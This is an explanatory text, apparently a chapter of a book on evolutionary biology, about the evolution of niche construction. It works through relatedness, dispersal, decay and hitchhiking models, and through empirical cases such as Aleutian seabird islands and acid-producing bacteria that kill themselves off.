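Using two loci with two alleles each simplifies the algebra, but traits such as body size vary continuously and depend on many genes. Fogarty and Wade (2022) model such traits in *Niche construction in quantitative traits*. In their model, the resource changes the trait itself, as when worms grow larger in richer soil, while in the two-locus model it changes which genotypes do best.

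Let z₁ be the recipient trait and z₂ the constructing trait. An individual's value for the recipient trait is

z₁(t) = a₁(t) + e₁(t) + Ψ × ΣᵢΣ_τ μ^τ z₂,ᵢ(t − τ).

The first term, a₁, is the individual's own heritable contribution, and e₁ is the part due to chance and circumstance. The double sum is the shared resource, which adds up the constructing trait of each of the N individuals (labelled i) in a group, over the present generation and the n generations before it. τ is the number of generations back, and μ is the share of the effect that survives each generation, much like λ₁ in the other model. Ψ is how strongly the resource affects the recipient trait, and it is negative if the resource makes the trait smaller.

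An individual's genes now affect the recipient trait in N individuals as well as in its own body, which changes how much heritable variation there is. Without the resource, the heritable variance in the recipient trait is G₁₁. With the resource it becomes

G₁₁ + 2NΨG₁₂ + N²Ψ²G₂₂,

where G₂₂ is the genetic variance in the constructing trait and G₁₂ measures how far the same genes tend to raise both traits. Fogarty and Wade plot a case in which G₁₁ is 4, G₁₂ is 2, G₂₂ is 1 and N is 5. If Ψ is 0.1, the heritable variance rises from 4 to 6.25. If Ψ is −0.1, it falls to 2.25.

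More heritable variation usually lets a trait respond faster to selection. Fogarty and Wade allow for selection on both traits, but the effect is easier to see when selection acts on the recipient trait alone. Their equation for the change in its average per generation then reduces to

Δz̄₁ = β[G₁₁ + ΨG₁₂(N + 1 + (N − 1)r + NrM) + Ψ²G₂₂(N + N(N − 1)r + N²rM)].

β is the strength of selection and r is the average relatedness within the group, meaning how much more likely than chance two members are to share the gene in question. M is μ + μ² + … + μⁿ, the total weight of earlier generations. In the plotted case β is 0.5, r is 0.1 and μ is 0.85. Without any effect of the resource, the average rises by 2 units per generation. With Ψ at 0.1, it rises by 2.68 if the resource lasts only for the generation that makes it, and by 3.02 if it lasts for another twenty.

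The inheritance speeds up evolution here, but about two thirds of the increase comes from what living individuals do for one another. M appears only in terms multiplied by r, so if the members of a group are no more closely related than they would be by chance, those terms are zero and the legacy of earlier generations adds nothing to this response. Using a different method, Lehmann reached a similar conclusion about the constructing trait, that shared ancestry is what connects selection now to effects on later generations.

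The model also complicates the measurement of heritability, which is normally the heritable share of a trait's total variance and so can't exceed 1. When individuals affect one another's traits, some heritable variation lies in their effects on others and doesn't show up as differences in their own trait. One common way of calculating heritability can then give a figure above 1. A breeder who predicted the response to selection from the resemblance between parents and offspring could be badly wrong. Research on crossbred chickens suggests that the birds' effects on one another may account for up to 87 per cent of the heritable variation in survival. Those effects are social, though, so the research doesn't show that a constructed resource would matter as much.

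Fogarty and Wade assume that the genetic variances stay constant, which is reasonable for a short period of weak selection on a trait influenced by many genes. Projecting these rates over the hundreds of generations that a durable resource might last would be risky.

### A resource that varies from place to place

In *Niche Construction on Environmental Gradients*, Han and Hui (2014) put the 1999 model on a grid of 200 by 200 cells. Each cell holds one individual and has its own R. Natural renewal, λ₃, increases steadily from the bottom of the grid to the top, as rainfall might increase up a hillside. In each generation, an individual mates with the fittest of its four neighbours. One of their offspring then takes its place, and fitter offspring are more likely to do so. The resource in the cell then changes according to the usual rule.

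The genotypes start out scattered at random and sort into two or three bands across the slope. The boundaries are sharp even though renewal changes smoothly, because selection on the recipient gene switches direction at an intermediate level of R. Stronger construction moves the boundaries towards the poorer end, where constructors can now make up for low renewal. Such boundaries can form without a sudden change in the soil or a barrier to movement.

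However, Han and Hui found that the gradient could sort the genotypes into bands without construction, as long as fitness depended on the resource. When fitness did not depend on the resource, no bands formed.

Average fitness also dips at the boundary between bands, most clearly when selection acts on the constructing locus. Han and Hui suggest that this "fitness valley" could reduce interbreeding between the populations on either side and so help them diverge. That is possible, but the model doesn't follow populations as they become separate species. Its individuals also always mate with their fittest neighbour. Few real animals could do this so reliably, and a less exact choice might blur the boundaries.

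## When selection favours building

A beaver dam deepens the pond for every beaver that lives there, including any that did not help build it. Whenever an organism uses energy to improve a place it shares, its neighbours benefit without doing the work and can put the energy they save into raising more young. The two-locus model did not cover this problem, because it concerned what happens to other traits once a constructing trait is common. A constructing trait that takes energy can spread because of the improvement it makes only if enough of the benefit reaches individuals that carry the gene for it.

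### The commons problem

Suppose twenty animals share a patch of ground, and one of them improves it. Doing the work means the builder has c fewer offspring, but the improvement produces a total benefit b, which the twenty share equally. If b is 10c, each animal gains 0.5c. The builder also loses c, so it ends up 0.5c worse off than if it had done nothing.

If all twenty build, each gains 10c and loses c by building, so its net gain is 9c compared with a group where nobody builds. An animal that stopped building would lose only 0.5c of the benefit and avoid losing c, which would raise its net gain to 9.5c. Non-builders therefore leave more offspring than the builders around them, even though every animal would do better if all of them built than if none did. This is a tragedy of the commons, named after a shared pasture that every herder has a reason to overgraze.

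In the models of Krakauer, Page and Erwin (2009, *Diversity, Dilemmas, and Monopolies of Niche Construction*), organisms divide their investment between construction and reproduction. When every strain can use the constructed resource, competition tends to eliminate the strains that construct it. Krakauer, Page and Erwin treat this as the basic dilemma of niche construction.

### What relatedness changes

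Builders do better if they tend to live among other builders. Let x be 1 for an animal that builds and 0 for one that doesn't, and let y be the share of its neighbours that build. In a group of n animals, its fitness is

w = 1 + (b/n)x + ((n − 1)/n)by − cx,

where 1 is the fitness of an animal in a group with no builders. The animal's own building changes its fitness by b/n − c. If all its neighbours build, that adds another ((n − 1)/n)b.

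Lehtonen and Otsuka (2023), in *Evolutionary game theory of continuous traits from a causal perspective*, show how to get from effects like these to the direction of evolution. They multiply the effect of the neighbours' trait by the relatedness r, and add the effect of the animal's own trait. If the sum is positive, the trait spreads. Here r is the covariance of x and y divided by the variance of x. For a trait that an animal either has or lacks, that is the share of builders among a builder's neighbours minus the share among a non-builder's neighbours. Building therefore spreads if

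b/n + ((n − 1)/n)rb > c.

This is a version of Hamilton's rule, named after the biologist William Hamilton, who worked out in the 1960s how selection can favour helping relatives even when the helper has fewer offspring as a result.

With b at 10c and n at 20, the left-hand side is 0.5c if r is 0, so building disappears. If r is 0.1, the neighbours' share adds 0.95c, bringing the total to 1.45c, and building spreads. The break-even value of r is just over 0.05. Without any relatedness, selection would favour the same building only in groups of fewer than ten. In very large groups the builder's own share is close to zero, and the condition becomes rb > c.

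Families meet this condition much more easily than groups of unrelated animals. In a beaver family of two unrelated parents and four young, a parent's average relatedness to the other five is 0.4. If all six share a dam's benefit equally, selection favours a parent building it when the total benefit is more than twice the fitness the parent loses by building. Among six unrelated beavers, the benefit would have to be more than six times the builder's loss. Beavers don't need to recognise their relatives for selection to favour building in families, as long as relatives live together.

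Lehtonen and Otsuka also connect this algebra to the difference between selection for a trait and selection of it. The effects in the formula are causal, provided that nothing else influences both building and fitness. If healthier animals both build more and leave more young, building could correlate with number of offspring even if it did nothing for the builder. A modeller can rule out such a common cause, but a field biologist has to check for one.

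Dawkins set much the same condition for extended phenotypes in 2004, when he replied to critics who wanted to broaden the idea. He required the benefit to return to the alleles responsible for variation in the effect. An architect's building fails this test because its design doesn't change how likely the architect's particular alleles are to spread. The inequality above is one way to measure whether enough of the benefit returns to the alleles responsible. It also shows that the benefit need not go to the builder, since relatives can carry the same alleles.

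### Keeping more than an equal share

Krakauer and colleagues found that niche construction can persist if the constructors monopolise the niche they construct, which they may do by living closer to the improvement than others do or by being better at exploiting it. In their models, monopolies can also let strains that invest differently in construction coexist.

It may not take much of a monopoly. Let q be the share of the benefit that the builder keeps, with the rest going to its neighbours. Building then spreads if

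qb + (1 − q)rb > c.

Suppose building lowers an organism's fitness by c and produces a total benefit b, of which the builder receives a fraction q. If b is 10c and the neighbours are unrelated, selection favours building when q exceeds 0.1, so a builder can lose almost nine tenths of the benefit to neighbours and still gain overall. An equal split in a group of twenty falls below this threshold, because it makes q 0.05.

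Legumes are a plausible example. They house bacteria in their roots that turn nitrogen from the air into a form plants can use. Kylafis and Loreau (2011), in *Niche construction in the light of niche theory*, note that a legume benefits directly from this nitrogen even though much of it may leak into the soil, where any plant can take it up. They also describe an introduced nitrogen-fixing tree, *Myrica faya*, that raised the amount of available nitrogen in Hawaiian forest soils, which favoured its own growth over that of other species. A constructor can therefore get more than its neighbours out of a shared resource. Enriching the soil may not be why nitrogen fixation evolved, though, since the nitrogen that the plant uses directly might be enough to explain it.

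An organism can also gain by making conditions worse for its competitors. *Sphagnum* mosses create cold, waterlogged bogs with little oxygen, where many other plants grow poorly. Some bacteria release toxins that suppress competing strains. Lehmann suggests that if such a toxin outlasts the cell that made it, selection could favour producing it because it harms later generations of competitors. The harm would have to fall on individuals less likely than average to carry the toxin gene.

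### When relatives compete for the same places

The relatedness condition assumes that extra offspring can find somewhere to live. If a patch has room for only a fixed number of adults, one animal's extra offspring can settle there only by displacing another's. Where relatives live together, the displaced offspring are likely to be relatives too.

Lehmann's model has this kind of crowding. Each group contains a fixed number of adults, which all breed once and die. Their young either stay or move to another group, and then compete for the vacant places. Selection on building depends on how it affects the builder's own fecundity, and the benefits to neighbours in the same generation cancel out completely. In the example with twenty animals, losing the 0.95c that came from relatives reduces the return from 1.45c to 0.5c, so building disappears even though r is still 0.1.

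Staying near home therefore helps builders less than it first appears to, because it raises relatedness but also makes relatives compete. Lehmann points out, though, that the life cycle he assumes is especially unfavourable. If adults survive to breed again alongside their grown offspring, competition no longer fully cancels the benefit of relatedness. This competition should also matter less for beavers than for animals that settle where they were born, because young beavers usually leave to set up their own territories.

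### Benefits after the builder's death

A lasting improvement can also benefit later occupants, some of whom will be the builder's descendants. Lehmann's main result is that selection can favour building because of these later benefits, even when benefits to living neighbours have no effect on selection. He calls the lasting effects "posthumous extended phenotypes". Selection weights each later benefit by the chance that the recipient inherited the builder's gene by direct descent.

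A simple case shows how this works. Suppose that a share d of the improvement decays each generation, and that a share m of the animals in each group come from elsewhere. After t generations the occupants share a benefit of b(1 − d)ᵗ. The chance that an occupant's copy of the gene traces back to this group is (1 − m)ᵗ, and the chance that it traces back to the builder is (1 − m)ᵗ/n. If we add up all the generations, including the builder's own share in the first, building spreads when

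(b/n) × 1/(1 − (1 − d)(1 − m)) > c.

If b/n is again 0.5c, a tenth of the improvement decays each generation and a tenth of the animals are immigrants, the left-hand side is 2.63c, so building spreads easily. If half the improvement decays and immigration stays the same, the left-hand side is only 0.91c, and building fails. It is also 0.91c if a tenth of the improvement decays but half the animals are immigrants. Decay and dispersal have the same effect in this formula because a benefit is lost to the gene whether it wears out or goes to other animals' descendants. If the whole improvement decays within a generation, the left-hand side is just the original 0.5c.

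Real animals often move to the next patch rather than to a random one. Lehmann also considers a habitat arranged in a line, such as a shore, where a builder's descendants gradually spread out in both directions. The chance of finding one of them at the original spot falls more slowly than in the simple case, roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of generations.

Where beaver ponds are as short-lived as in the Adirondacks, most of a dam's benefit must come during the builder's lifetime. Soil lasts long enough for benefits that come after the builder's death to matter. Whether those benefits favour soil-building in earthworms would depend largely on how many of the worms in a patch descend from earlier residents, which cannot be inferred from the age of the soil.

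The same reasoning applies to organisms that could spare their environment rather than improve it. Lehmann models animals that consume a resource such as nitrogen or water, and considers a mutation that makes its carriers consume slightly less. If leaving a unit of the resource only makes that unit available to others, restraint cannot evolve, because the animal gives up as much as the others gain in total, and some of them are not its descendants. Selection then drives the resource to extinction. But if consumption also slows the resource's renewal, the others gain more than the animal gives up, and selection can favour restraint. It favours restraint less readily if offspring disperse far or animals forage widely.

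These results assume that selection is weak, population size is constant, and every place is equally good. A more recent simulation dropped the last of these assumptions.

### Simulating the evolution of construction

Scheiner, Barfield and Holt (2022), in *The factors that favor adaptive habitat construction versus non‐adaptive environmental conditioning*, simulated individuals that could improve their group's environment. The simplest runs had 512 individuals, divided into anything from 256 groups of two to 16 groups of 32. Each group's environment had a baseline state and an optimum 10 units above it. Construction moved the environment away from the baseline, and between generations the environment decayed part of the way back, usually by half.

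Five genes determined how much each individual built, B, which could range from 0 to 5 units. Five more determined another trait, T, which had to match the current environment, S. The group's total construction was

ΔH = ΣB/(1 + 0.2ΣB),

where ΣB is the sum of what its members attempted. Each additional builder therefore added less, and no group could add more than 5 units in a generation. An individual survived to breed with probability

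W = f × exp(−(T − S)²/32) − 0.002B.

The exponential term is 1 when the trait matches the environment and falls as they diverge. In most runs f was 1 at the optimal environment and 0.5 at the baseline. Building at full effort reduced survival by only 0.01, a small loss compared with the possible gain from a better environment.

The commons problem arises here too. In a group of eight at the baseline, with traits that match their environment, a lone individual building at full effort adds 2.5 units, which raises f from 0.5 to 0.625 for everyone. Their traits still suit the old environment, so survival rises by only about 0.014. Building lowers the builder's own survival by 0.01, leaving it a net gain of about 0.004, while its neighbours keep the full increase. If the other seven already build at full effort and traits have evolved to match the result, an eighth builder adds only about 0.07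 units. This raises survival by about 0.0035, roughly a third of what the builder loses by building. Unlike in the example with twenty animals, neighbours don't use up the benefit, so adding members to the group doesn't divide it into smaller shares, but it does lower the average relatedness.

The researchers compared two life histories. In "select first", individuals build, face selection in the environment they have just improved, and only then disperse. In "move first", they disperse between building and selection, so a builder that leaves its group gets nothing from its own work. Each simulation ran for 1,000 generations, with 20 repeats for every combination of settings.

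When selection came first, groups of four or more evolved similar amounts of construction, and the dispersal rate made no difference because the builders had benefited before anyone moved. When dispersal came first, groups of four evolved the strongest tendency to build, and construction declined as more individuals dispersed. Groups of two went extinct under this life history, so smaller groups were not always better. The researchers note that their rules for reproduction increase competition between relatives in very small groups.

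Faster decay made individuals more inclined to build, which appears to contradict Lehmann's result. Scheiner and colleagues explain that faster decay concentrates the benefit on the builder and its immediate offspring. A simpler reason is that faster decay requires more upkeep. To hold the environment 10 units above its baseline, a group has to add 1 unit per generation if a tenth of the improvement decays, but 5 units if half of it does. A weaker tendency to build when improvements last longer therefore need not mean that selection has stopped favouring construction. Lehmann's condition concerns whether more construction is beneficial at all, and it contains no optimum that organisms can reach or overshoot.

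#### Groups that built too much

In groups of 32 that dispersed before selection, high rates of decay led to almost no construction. At a decay rate of 20%, about half of the results showed almost no construction, while about a third were near the maximum, with the environment some 24 units above its baseline. The optimum is 10, and by the formula for f, an environment this far above it is worse than an unaltered one.

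Scheiner and colleagues attribute this to a trap. Because 44% of individuals dispersed before selection, how much an individual built was only loosely related to the conditions it then faced. Decay was also so slow that a population that had overshot the optimum never brought the environment back down to it.

The starting conditions probably helped to keep construction at a harmful level. Each individual began by attempting 2.5 units of construction on average, and 32 of them together added about 4.7 units per generation. At a decay rate of 20%, that takes the environment past its optimum within three generations, before selection has had much time to act. The researchers acknowledge that starting with so much construction might explain the split. The split occurred in only a narrow range of settings, but it shows that a constructing trait can persist at a level that harms the population.

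#### Environments that vary

Random changes from one generation to the next had almost no effect on how much construction evolved, contrary to what the researchers had predicted. They suggest that such changes acted as noise around the final equilibrium and might matter more in early generations.

Differences between places mattered more. For these runs the researchers arranged 50 groups of eight in a line, with baselines rising steadily from about −10 to +10. In one version, every group's optimum was 10 units above its own baseline, so all groups needed the same amount of construction. In the other, the optimum was 10 everywhere, so groups at the poor end needed to raise their environment by about 20 units and groups at the rich end hardly needed to build.

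Construction evolved most successfully when every group needed the same amount and selection came before dispersal. When groups needed different amounts, they evolved different tendencies to build only under very strong selection, yet the other trait, T, always evolved to match the local environment. Scheiner and colleagues explain that selection on construction is weaker because it acts only through construction's effects on the environment, whereas selection acts on T directly. Populations also adapted less well when individuals could move to any group along the line than when they moved only to nearby groups, where the environment was usually much like the one they had left. When individuals could go anywhere, moved often and did so before selection, little or no construction evolved, especially in the version where every group needed the same amount.

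Part of the difficulty in the version with a single optimum came from the design. Half of the improvement decayed each generation and construction was limited to 5 units, so no group could hold its environment more than 10 units above its baseline. Groups at the poor end could therefore never have reached the optimum. But the design does not explain why groups at the rich end kept building, so the obstacle the researchers identify seems real.

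Differences between places can be an obstacle to selection for building when construction is "unresponsive", meaning that genes alone determine how much an individual builds. A beaver that starts building when it hears running water is responding to its environment, so the same genes can produce a lot of building on one stream and none on a deep lake. Differences between places should be much less of an obstacle for animals like this.

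Scheiner and colleagues conclude that selection favours adaptive construction only under "a relatively narrow set of circumstances". The benefits must go mainly to the builder or its close relatives, and the way the environment varies must suit the way the organisms move. Nests, hives, termite mounds and beaver dams fit this description well. General changes to soil, water or air mostly don't, and the researchers suspect that many are incidental effects. Benefits to other species will usually be too diffuse to make selection favour construction.

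The first condition is better supported, because it agrees with Hamilton's rule and with several earlier models built in different ways. It would be harder to meet if building cost more than the 1% in the simulation. The second condition depends more on the simulation's design, especially on unresponsive building. The simulation can't show how common the right circumstances are in nature, which would require measuring costs, benefits and relatedness in real populations.

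### Does construction usually pay the constructor?

Proponents of niche construction theory had already given a more optimistic answer. In *On the Breadth and Significance of Niche Construction*, Laland, Odling-Smee and Feldman (2005) reply to three philosophers who had reviewed their book. They expect most niche construction to be "positive", meaning that it increases the constructor's fitness in the short term. They distinguish this from the claim that most construction improves the fit between organisms and their environment, which they don't make. They argue that when organisms degrade their surroundings, it is usually because doing so benefits them in the short term.

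This is a reasonable expectation, since selection tends to remove activities that take effort and bring no benefit. But the benefit may not come from the altered environment. Kim Sterelny, one of the reviewers, had objected that actions are beneficial because of their effects on the agent rather than on its surroundings, and Laland and colleagues agreed.

An earthworm that burrows is immediately less likely to dry out. Burrowing also improves the soil, but this improvement builds up over many generations and helps every worm in the field. The immediate benefit could explain burrowing on its own. The shared benefit would add to selection for burrowing only if it met the conditions on relatedness, dispersal and decay.

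We can add the immediate benefit to the earlier condition. If an activity gives the actor a private benefit p, it spreads when

p + b/n + ((n − 1)/n)rb > c.

If p is greater than c, the activity spreads when b is zero and can spread even when b is negative. With p at 2c, b at −10c and twenty unrelated animals, the left-hand side is 1.5c, so the activity spreads although it harms the group five times as much as it benefits the actor. If r is 0.1 and relatives don't compete, the left-hand side falls to 0.55c and selection opposes the activity. So even if we expect construction to benefit the constructor, it may improve the environment, worsen it or change it in ways that make no difference to anyone.

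The two-locus model cannot settle when selection favours building either. Laland and colleagues acknowledge that any increase in the model's resource benefits the whole population, so builders gain no advantage over non-builders.

Their reply is stronger on collective building. Sterelny had suggested that construction shows signs of design when individuals have large effects on their own surroundings, but not when many small effects accumulate. Laland and colleagues point out that colonies build termite nests, families build beaver dams, and some spiders build communal webs that work as well as solitary ones. They also mention gut bacteria that poison their competitors. Selection has favoured making the toxin, even though each cell contributes very little and nearby cells of the same strain benefit as much as the cell that made it. The models support this argument, because in them selection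 depends on how much of the benefit reaches carriers of the gene, and that amount can be greater in a large colony of close relatives than in a small group of strangers.

Comparing populations can help show whether selection favours an activity for its effect on shared surroundings. Scheiner and colleagues predict more construction where dispersal is limited. Because limited dispersal also raises relatedness, they recommend comparing populations in which dispersal and population size vary independently. If selection favours burrowing in earthworms partly because their descendants inherit better soil, earthworms should burrow more where their offspring stay nearby. If it favours burrowing only because it keeps them from drying out, dispersal should make little difference.

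## By-products, hitchhiking traits and self-inflicted damage

An activity can spread because of its immediate benefit, as burrowing may have in earthworms, and alter a whole landscape as a by-product that selection never favoured. The size of the by-product depends on how many organisms produce it and for how long, which may have little to do with whether it benefits any of them.

### Snail droppings and seabird guano

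Limestone rocks cover about 70 per cent of the ground in the Central Negev Highlands of Israel. Three species of snail, each less than a centimetre long, feed there at night on lichens that grow inside the rock, according to the Centre for Australian National Biodiversity Research's *Snails, rocks and lichens in the Negev Desert*. The snails swallow rock along with the lichen, rest under stones during the day and leave their droppings on the soil. *Fertilization of the desert soil by rock-eating snails* (1990) estimates that they move 22 to 27 milligrams of nitrogen per square metre to the soil each year. This is about 11 per cent of the nitrogen reaching the soil, in a desert where a shortage of nitrogen can limit plant growth.

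If someone removed the droppings every day, the snails would be just as well fed. Richer soil might help them indirectly, but it would also help any snail that ate less rock.

Seabirds have a more visible effect. They carry nutrients from the ocean to the islands where they breed, and their guano turns shrubland into lush grassland. Laland and colleagues cite this as another effect that is not an adaptation. Much of the evidence comes from islands that lost their birds. Croll, Maron and colleagues (2005), in *Introduced predators transform subarctic islands from grassland to tundra*, studied Alaska's Aleutian Islands, where people had introduced arctic foxes. The foxes ate seabirds, so fewer nutrients reached the soil, and dwarf shrubs and other low plants replaced the grass. The researchers compared nine islands with foxes and nine without, according to the Geophysical Institute's *Arctic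 foxes made Aleutians less green*. One fox-free island had 1.7 million breeding seabirds, while a similar island with foxes had 7,000.

Islands with and without foxes might also have differed in other ways. In *An introduced predator alters Aleutian Island plant communities by thwarting nutrient subsidies*, Maron, Estes and colleagues (2006) still found differences after allowing for island size and distance from shore. They also added fertiliser for four years, which increased the mass of grasses and similar plants 24-fold and shifted the vegetation towards the kind found on fox-free islands. This is strong evidence that nutrients alone can produce the grassland. The foxes' effect on the plants was also a by-product, because the foxes benefited from eating birds regardless of which plants grew afterwards.

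### How a costly trait can hitchhike

A constructing trait can also spread by hitchhiking with an allele that its own effects favour. In the two-locus model, the constructing allele E added to a resource that favoured allele A at another locus. Random mating kept separating the two alleles, so A's success did little to spread E. Silver and Di Paolo (2006), in *Spatial effects favour the evolution of niche construction*, gave each individual in that model a location, and E's own effects then carried it to fixation under a broad range of conditions.

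*Runaway cultural niche construction* (Rendell, Fogarty and Laland, 2011) describes the process in more detail, with E as a practice that children learn from their parents and A still an allele. In the basic version, a child acquires the practice half the time if only one parent has it, so it passes down families much as a gene would.

The simulation has 3,600 individuals on a grid of 60 by 60 cells, one per cell, and each cell has its own level of the resource, R. Individuals mate with one of their eight nearest neighbours. The young grow up in one parent's cell, then settle there or in one of the eight cells around it, replacing the occupant. In each generation a cell keeps 70 per cent of its resource, gains 0.1 from outside and gains another 0.2 if its occupant constructs. R therefore settles at 1 where individuals always construct and at one third where they never do.

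The table shows the fitness these rules give when constructing costs 0.05.

| Individual | R = 1 (constructed) | R = 1/3 (not constructed) |
|---|---|---|
| AA, doesn't construct | 1.30 | 1.10 |
| AA, constructs | 1.25 | 1.05 |
| aa, doesn't construct | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| aa, constructs | 0.95 | 1.15 |

Constructing always lowers fitness by 0.05, but AA constructors in constructed cells still have higher fitness (1.25) than aa non-constructors in unconstructed cells (1.20). E can spread if each of these two combinations stays together.

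The cluster starts with a few constructors that happen to live near one another. They raise R in their cells until A does better there than a. If R starts at one third, a single generation of construction raises it past 0.5, the level above which selection favours A. Because mates and offspring stay nearby, the cluster soon consists mostly of AA constructors, with aa non-constructors outside it and a band of mixed genotypes in between. Constructors in this band also raise R, which favours A. Because A is more common among constructors than among their neighbours, E increases along with A and the cluster expands.

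However, a small cluster can fail. Its edge curves sharply, so more young arrive in the boundary from outside than from inside. This imbalance shrinks as the cluster grows, and clusters above a critical size usually keep growing until E is universal.

Rendell and colleagues compare this with runaway sexual selection, which the geneticist Ronald Fisher proposed in 1930. If many females prefer males with an ornament that reduces survival, selection can still favour the ornament. Females with the preference tend to mate with ornamented males, so their offspring inherit both, and the preference spreads with the ornament. E corresponds to the preference and A to the ornament.

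#### What separates the two traits

If individuals mate and settle across the whole grid instead of among neighbours, the association does not form, as in the original two-locus model. A constructor's offspring are then no more likely than others to live where R is high. The association survived moderate amounts of learning from neighbours but broke down when the chance of learning from someone other than a parent exceeded 0.8.

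A high cost of construction can also cancel the advantage of staying local. E still benefited somewhat from local mating when construction cost 5 per cent, but at 10 per cent the local and well-mixed populations ended up much the same. This may be because, using the values in the table, a cost of 0.1 would give AA constructors in constructed cells a fitness of 1.20, the same as aa non-constructors elsewhere. The benefit available to E depends on the constants the researchers chose for the resource, and they acknowledge that E and A don't evolve together with other values.

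Hitchhiking also ends once everyone carries the favoured allele. Rendell and colleagues saw this when they added a third trait, an allele B that made construction more effective but reduced its carrier's fitness. B spread with A and E only on the grid, and only when construction was fairly weak. Strong construction filled the cells with resource and fixed A and E before B became associated with them.

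#### Is the construction really a by-product?

Laland and colleagues describe such cases as selection of the constructing trait without selection for it. This fits the table in one respect, since an individual with E always does worse than one without E that has otherwise the same genes and surroundings. But E's spread depends on its effect on the environment, whereas colour made no difference to how Sober's toy sorted marbles. If E stopped adding to the resource, A would lose its advantage and E would no longer spread with it.

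The young also grow up in a parent's cell, so a constructor's offspring are among those that benefit from its work. This resembles Lehmann's argument about benefits that outlast the builder. It seems more accurate to say that selection favours E and A in combination, partly because of E's effect on the resource. The snails' droppings are a much clearer example of a by-product.

### Bacteria that poison themselves

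In *Ecological suicide in microbes* (2018), Ratzke, Denk and Gore grew a soil bacterium of the genus *Paenibacillus* in a liquid containing 1 per cent glucose. Every hour they measured the acidity and estimated the number of living cells by growing samples into colonies. The bacteria multiplied at first, releasing organic acids that lowered the pH from a neutral 7 to around 4, which made the liquid about a thousand times more acidic. The cells then began to die, and after 24 hours the researchers found none that could still form colonies.

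To test whether acid was killing the bacteria, researchers added more phosphate buffer, which resists changes in pH. The bacteria died out with 10 millimoles of phosphate per litre, died more slowly with 14, and survived with 100.

Slowing the bacteria's growth could also save them. They survived with less sugar, because smaller populations produced less acid. They also survived moderate doses of alcohol, salt or the antibiotic kanamycin, but higher doses killed them. With 26 millimoles of buffer, cultures grew if they started with few cells but died out if they started with many. When the researchers moved a hundredth of each culture into fresh liquid every day, its population rose and fell, because a dense population one day left few survivors for the next.

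Ratzke and colleagues then screened 119 soil strains and selected those that changed the pH most, in either direction. Of the 21 whose results they plot, five died out with little buffer but grew with more, four grew less well with little buffer, eleven grew about equally well either way, and one grew better with little buffer. This suggests that self-destruction is fairly common among bacteria that strongly change their surroundings, but it could be much rarer among soil bacteria in general.

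Shifting the environment's pH in the same direction can help one species and harm another. *Corynebacterium ammoniagenes* and *Pseudomonas veronii* both make their medium more alkaline, according to *Modifying and reacting to the environmental pH can drive bacterial interactions*. *C. ammoniagenes* grows better as a result and needs a minimum number of cells to get started, while *P. veronii* can drive itself extinct.

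It is harder to know how often this happens outside the laboratory. Ratzke and colleagues note that bacteria can be at least as dense in soil as they were in the cultures, and that soil resists changes in pH slightly less than the culture medium did. But soil bacteria also live among other species. *Two-tiered mutualism improves survival and competitiveness of cross-feeding soil bacteria* describes a strain of *Bacillus* that, when grown alone, lowered the pH of its medium from 7.0 to 4.1, and almost all of it died within two days. When it grew with a strain of *Delftia*, the pH stayed around 7.9 and the *Bacillus* survived. A species that destroys itself in a pure culture may therefore survive in a mixed community.

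### Why selection may not prevent it

Ratzke and colleagues speculate that digesting sugar quickly benefits each bacterium even though it harms the population. Suppose a fast strain doubles every hour and a slower, less acidifying strain doubles every two hours. If they start in equal numbers, after eight hours each original fast cell has 256 descendants and each slow cell has 16, so the fast strain makes up 94 per cent of the population. The acid affects both strains equally, so if a few cells reach fresh sugar before the rest die, nearly all of them will be from the fast strain.

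The slow-growing strain could still win if the strains lived apart, because its populations would survive and could colonise places where the fast-growing strain had died out. The strains would have to mix rarely enough that fast cells didn't take over the surviving populations first.

The 24-hour experiments don't test this explanation, since each culture contained one strain and the researchers were measuring survival rather than evolution. Some evidence also suggests that selection can prevent such deaths. Ratzke and colleagues cite several species of *Burkholderia* that normally use chemical signals to detect crowding and change their metabolism before they poison themselves, whereas mutants that lack the signalling system die.

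Biologists use the term "evolutionary suicide" for a population that adapts in a way that threatens its own survival. It occurs in many kinds of ecological model but has received little attention in experiments, according to *Cannibalism prevents evolutionary suicide of ontogenetic omnivores in life‐history intraguild predation systems*. Ecological suicide in bacteria may result from this process, but researchers can't tell how the fatal trait evolved just from seeing a population die.

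### When nobody maintains the habitat

A population can also destroy its habitat by ceasing to maintain it. Wetherington and Keymer (2020), in *Expansion, Exploitation and Extinction*, simulated a grid of 256 by 256 patches that random events kept making uninhabitable. Only constructors could restore these patches, and each divided its effort between restoring them and colonising vacant ones. Without competitors, constructors could withstand the highest rate of destruction when they spent about 40 per cent of their effort on restoration.

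The researchers then added exploiters, which put all their effort into colonising. When constructors' restoration could benefit any patch on the grid, exploiters took the restored patches and drove the constructors extinct. With no constructors left to restore the habitat, the exploiters died out too. When constructors restored only the four patches next to their own, the two types could coexist, because constructors were well placed to occupy what they had restored. Krakauer and his co-authors had already identified this advantage of monopolising a constructed niche. When restoration reached 40 or 112 patches, a wider range of conditions led to collapse.

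Faster habitat destruction could help constructors against exploiters, because it cut exploiters off from habitable patches while constructors could restore their own. When destruction was slow, exploiters had time to surround the constructors and take the space they needed. But without exploiters present, constructors that restored only local habitat spread more slowly than those with a longer reach.

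Wetherington and Keymer kept both strategies fixed, so their model shows what exploiters do once they exist but not how they evolve. *Dynamics of niche construction in adaptable populations evolving in diverse environments* (Nisioti and Moulin-Frier, 2023) allowed the amount of construction to evolve. An individual's construction gene raised or lowered the state of the niche where it reproduced, and that state determined how many individuals the niche could hold and which ones did best there. Other genes set the state an individual preferred, the range it could tolerate and its mutation rate.

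Construction stayed within bounds although it carried no explicit penalty, which Nisioti and Moulin-Frier attribute to the populations' ability to regulate themselves. But the simulation also limited construction by capping the construction gene and removing half of any change to a niche each generation. Because of this decay, a population that added a constant amount S per generation could never raise a niche more than 2S above its natural state.

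Construction could still move a population a long way without any evident benefit. In nine of ten runs with 100 niches arranged in a line, the population ended up at one end. At first, the population's total construction was slightly positive or negative by chance. Selection then favoured individuals that preferred the altered state. Those individuals could live in the next niche along, where the process repeated. Populations that couldn't construct stayed near the middle.

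All ten populations confined to a single niche went extinct, five after lowering the niche's state and five after raising it. More niches made extinction less likely but did not prevent it. Four populations out of ten died out with 20 niches, three with 50 and two with 100. These counts contradict Nisioti and Moulin-Frier's conclusion that extinction occurs only when there is a single niche.

Having more niches helped a population because it could leave one it had damaged. In one run, the population repeatedly made a group of niches uninhabitable, moved to the niches on either side and returned once the damage had faded. Eventually some individuals began raising the state of their niches, and the population went extinct because its mutation rate had become too low for it to adapt. *Paenibacillus* in a sealed tube is more like a population with one niche, since it can't escape the acid it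 makes.

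## Cyanobacteria and the oxygen in the air

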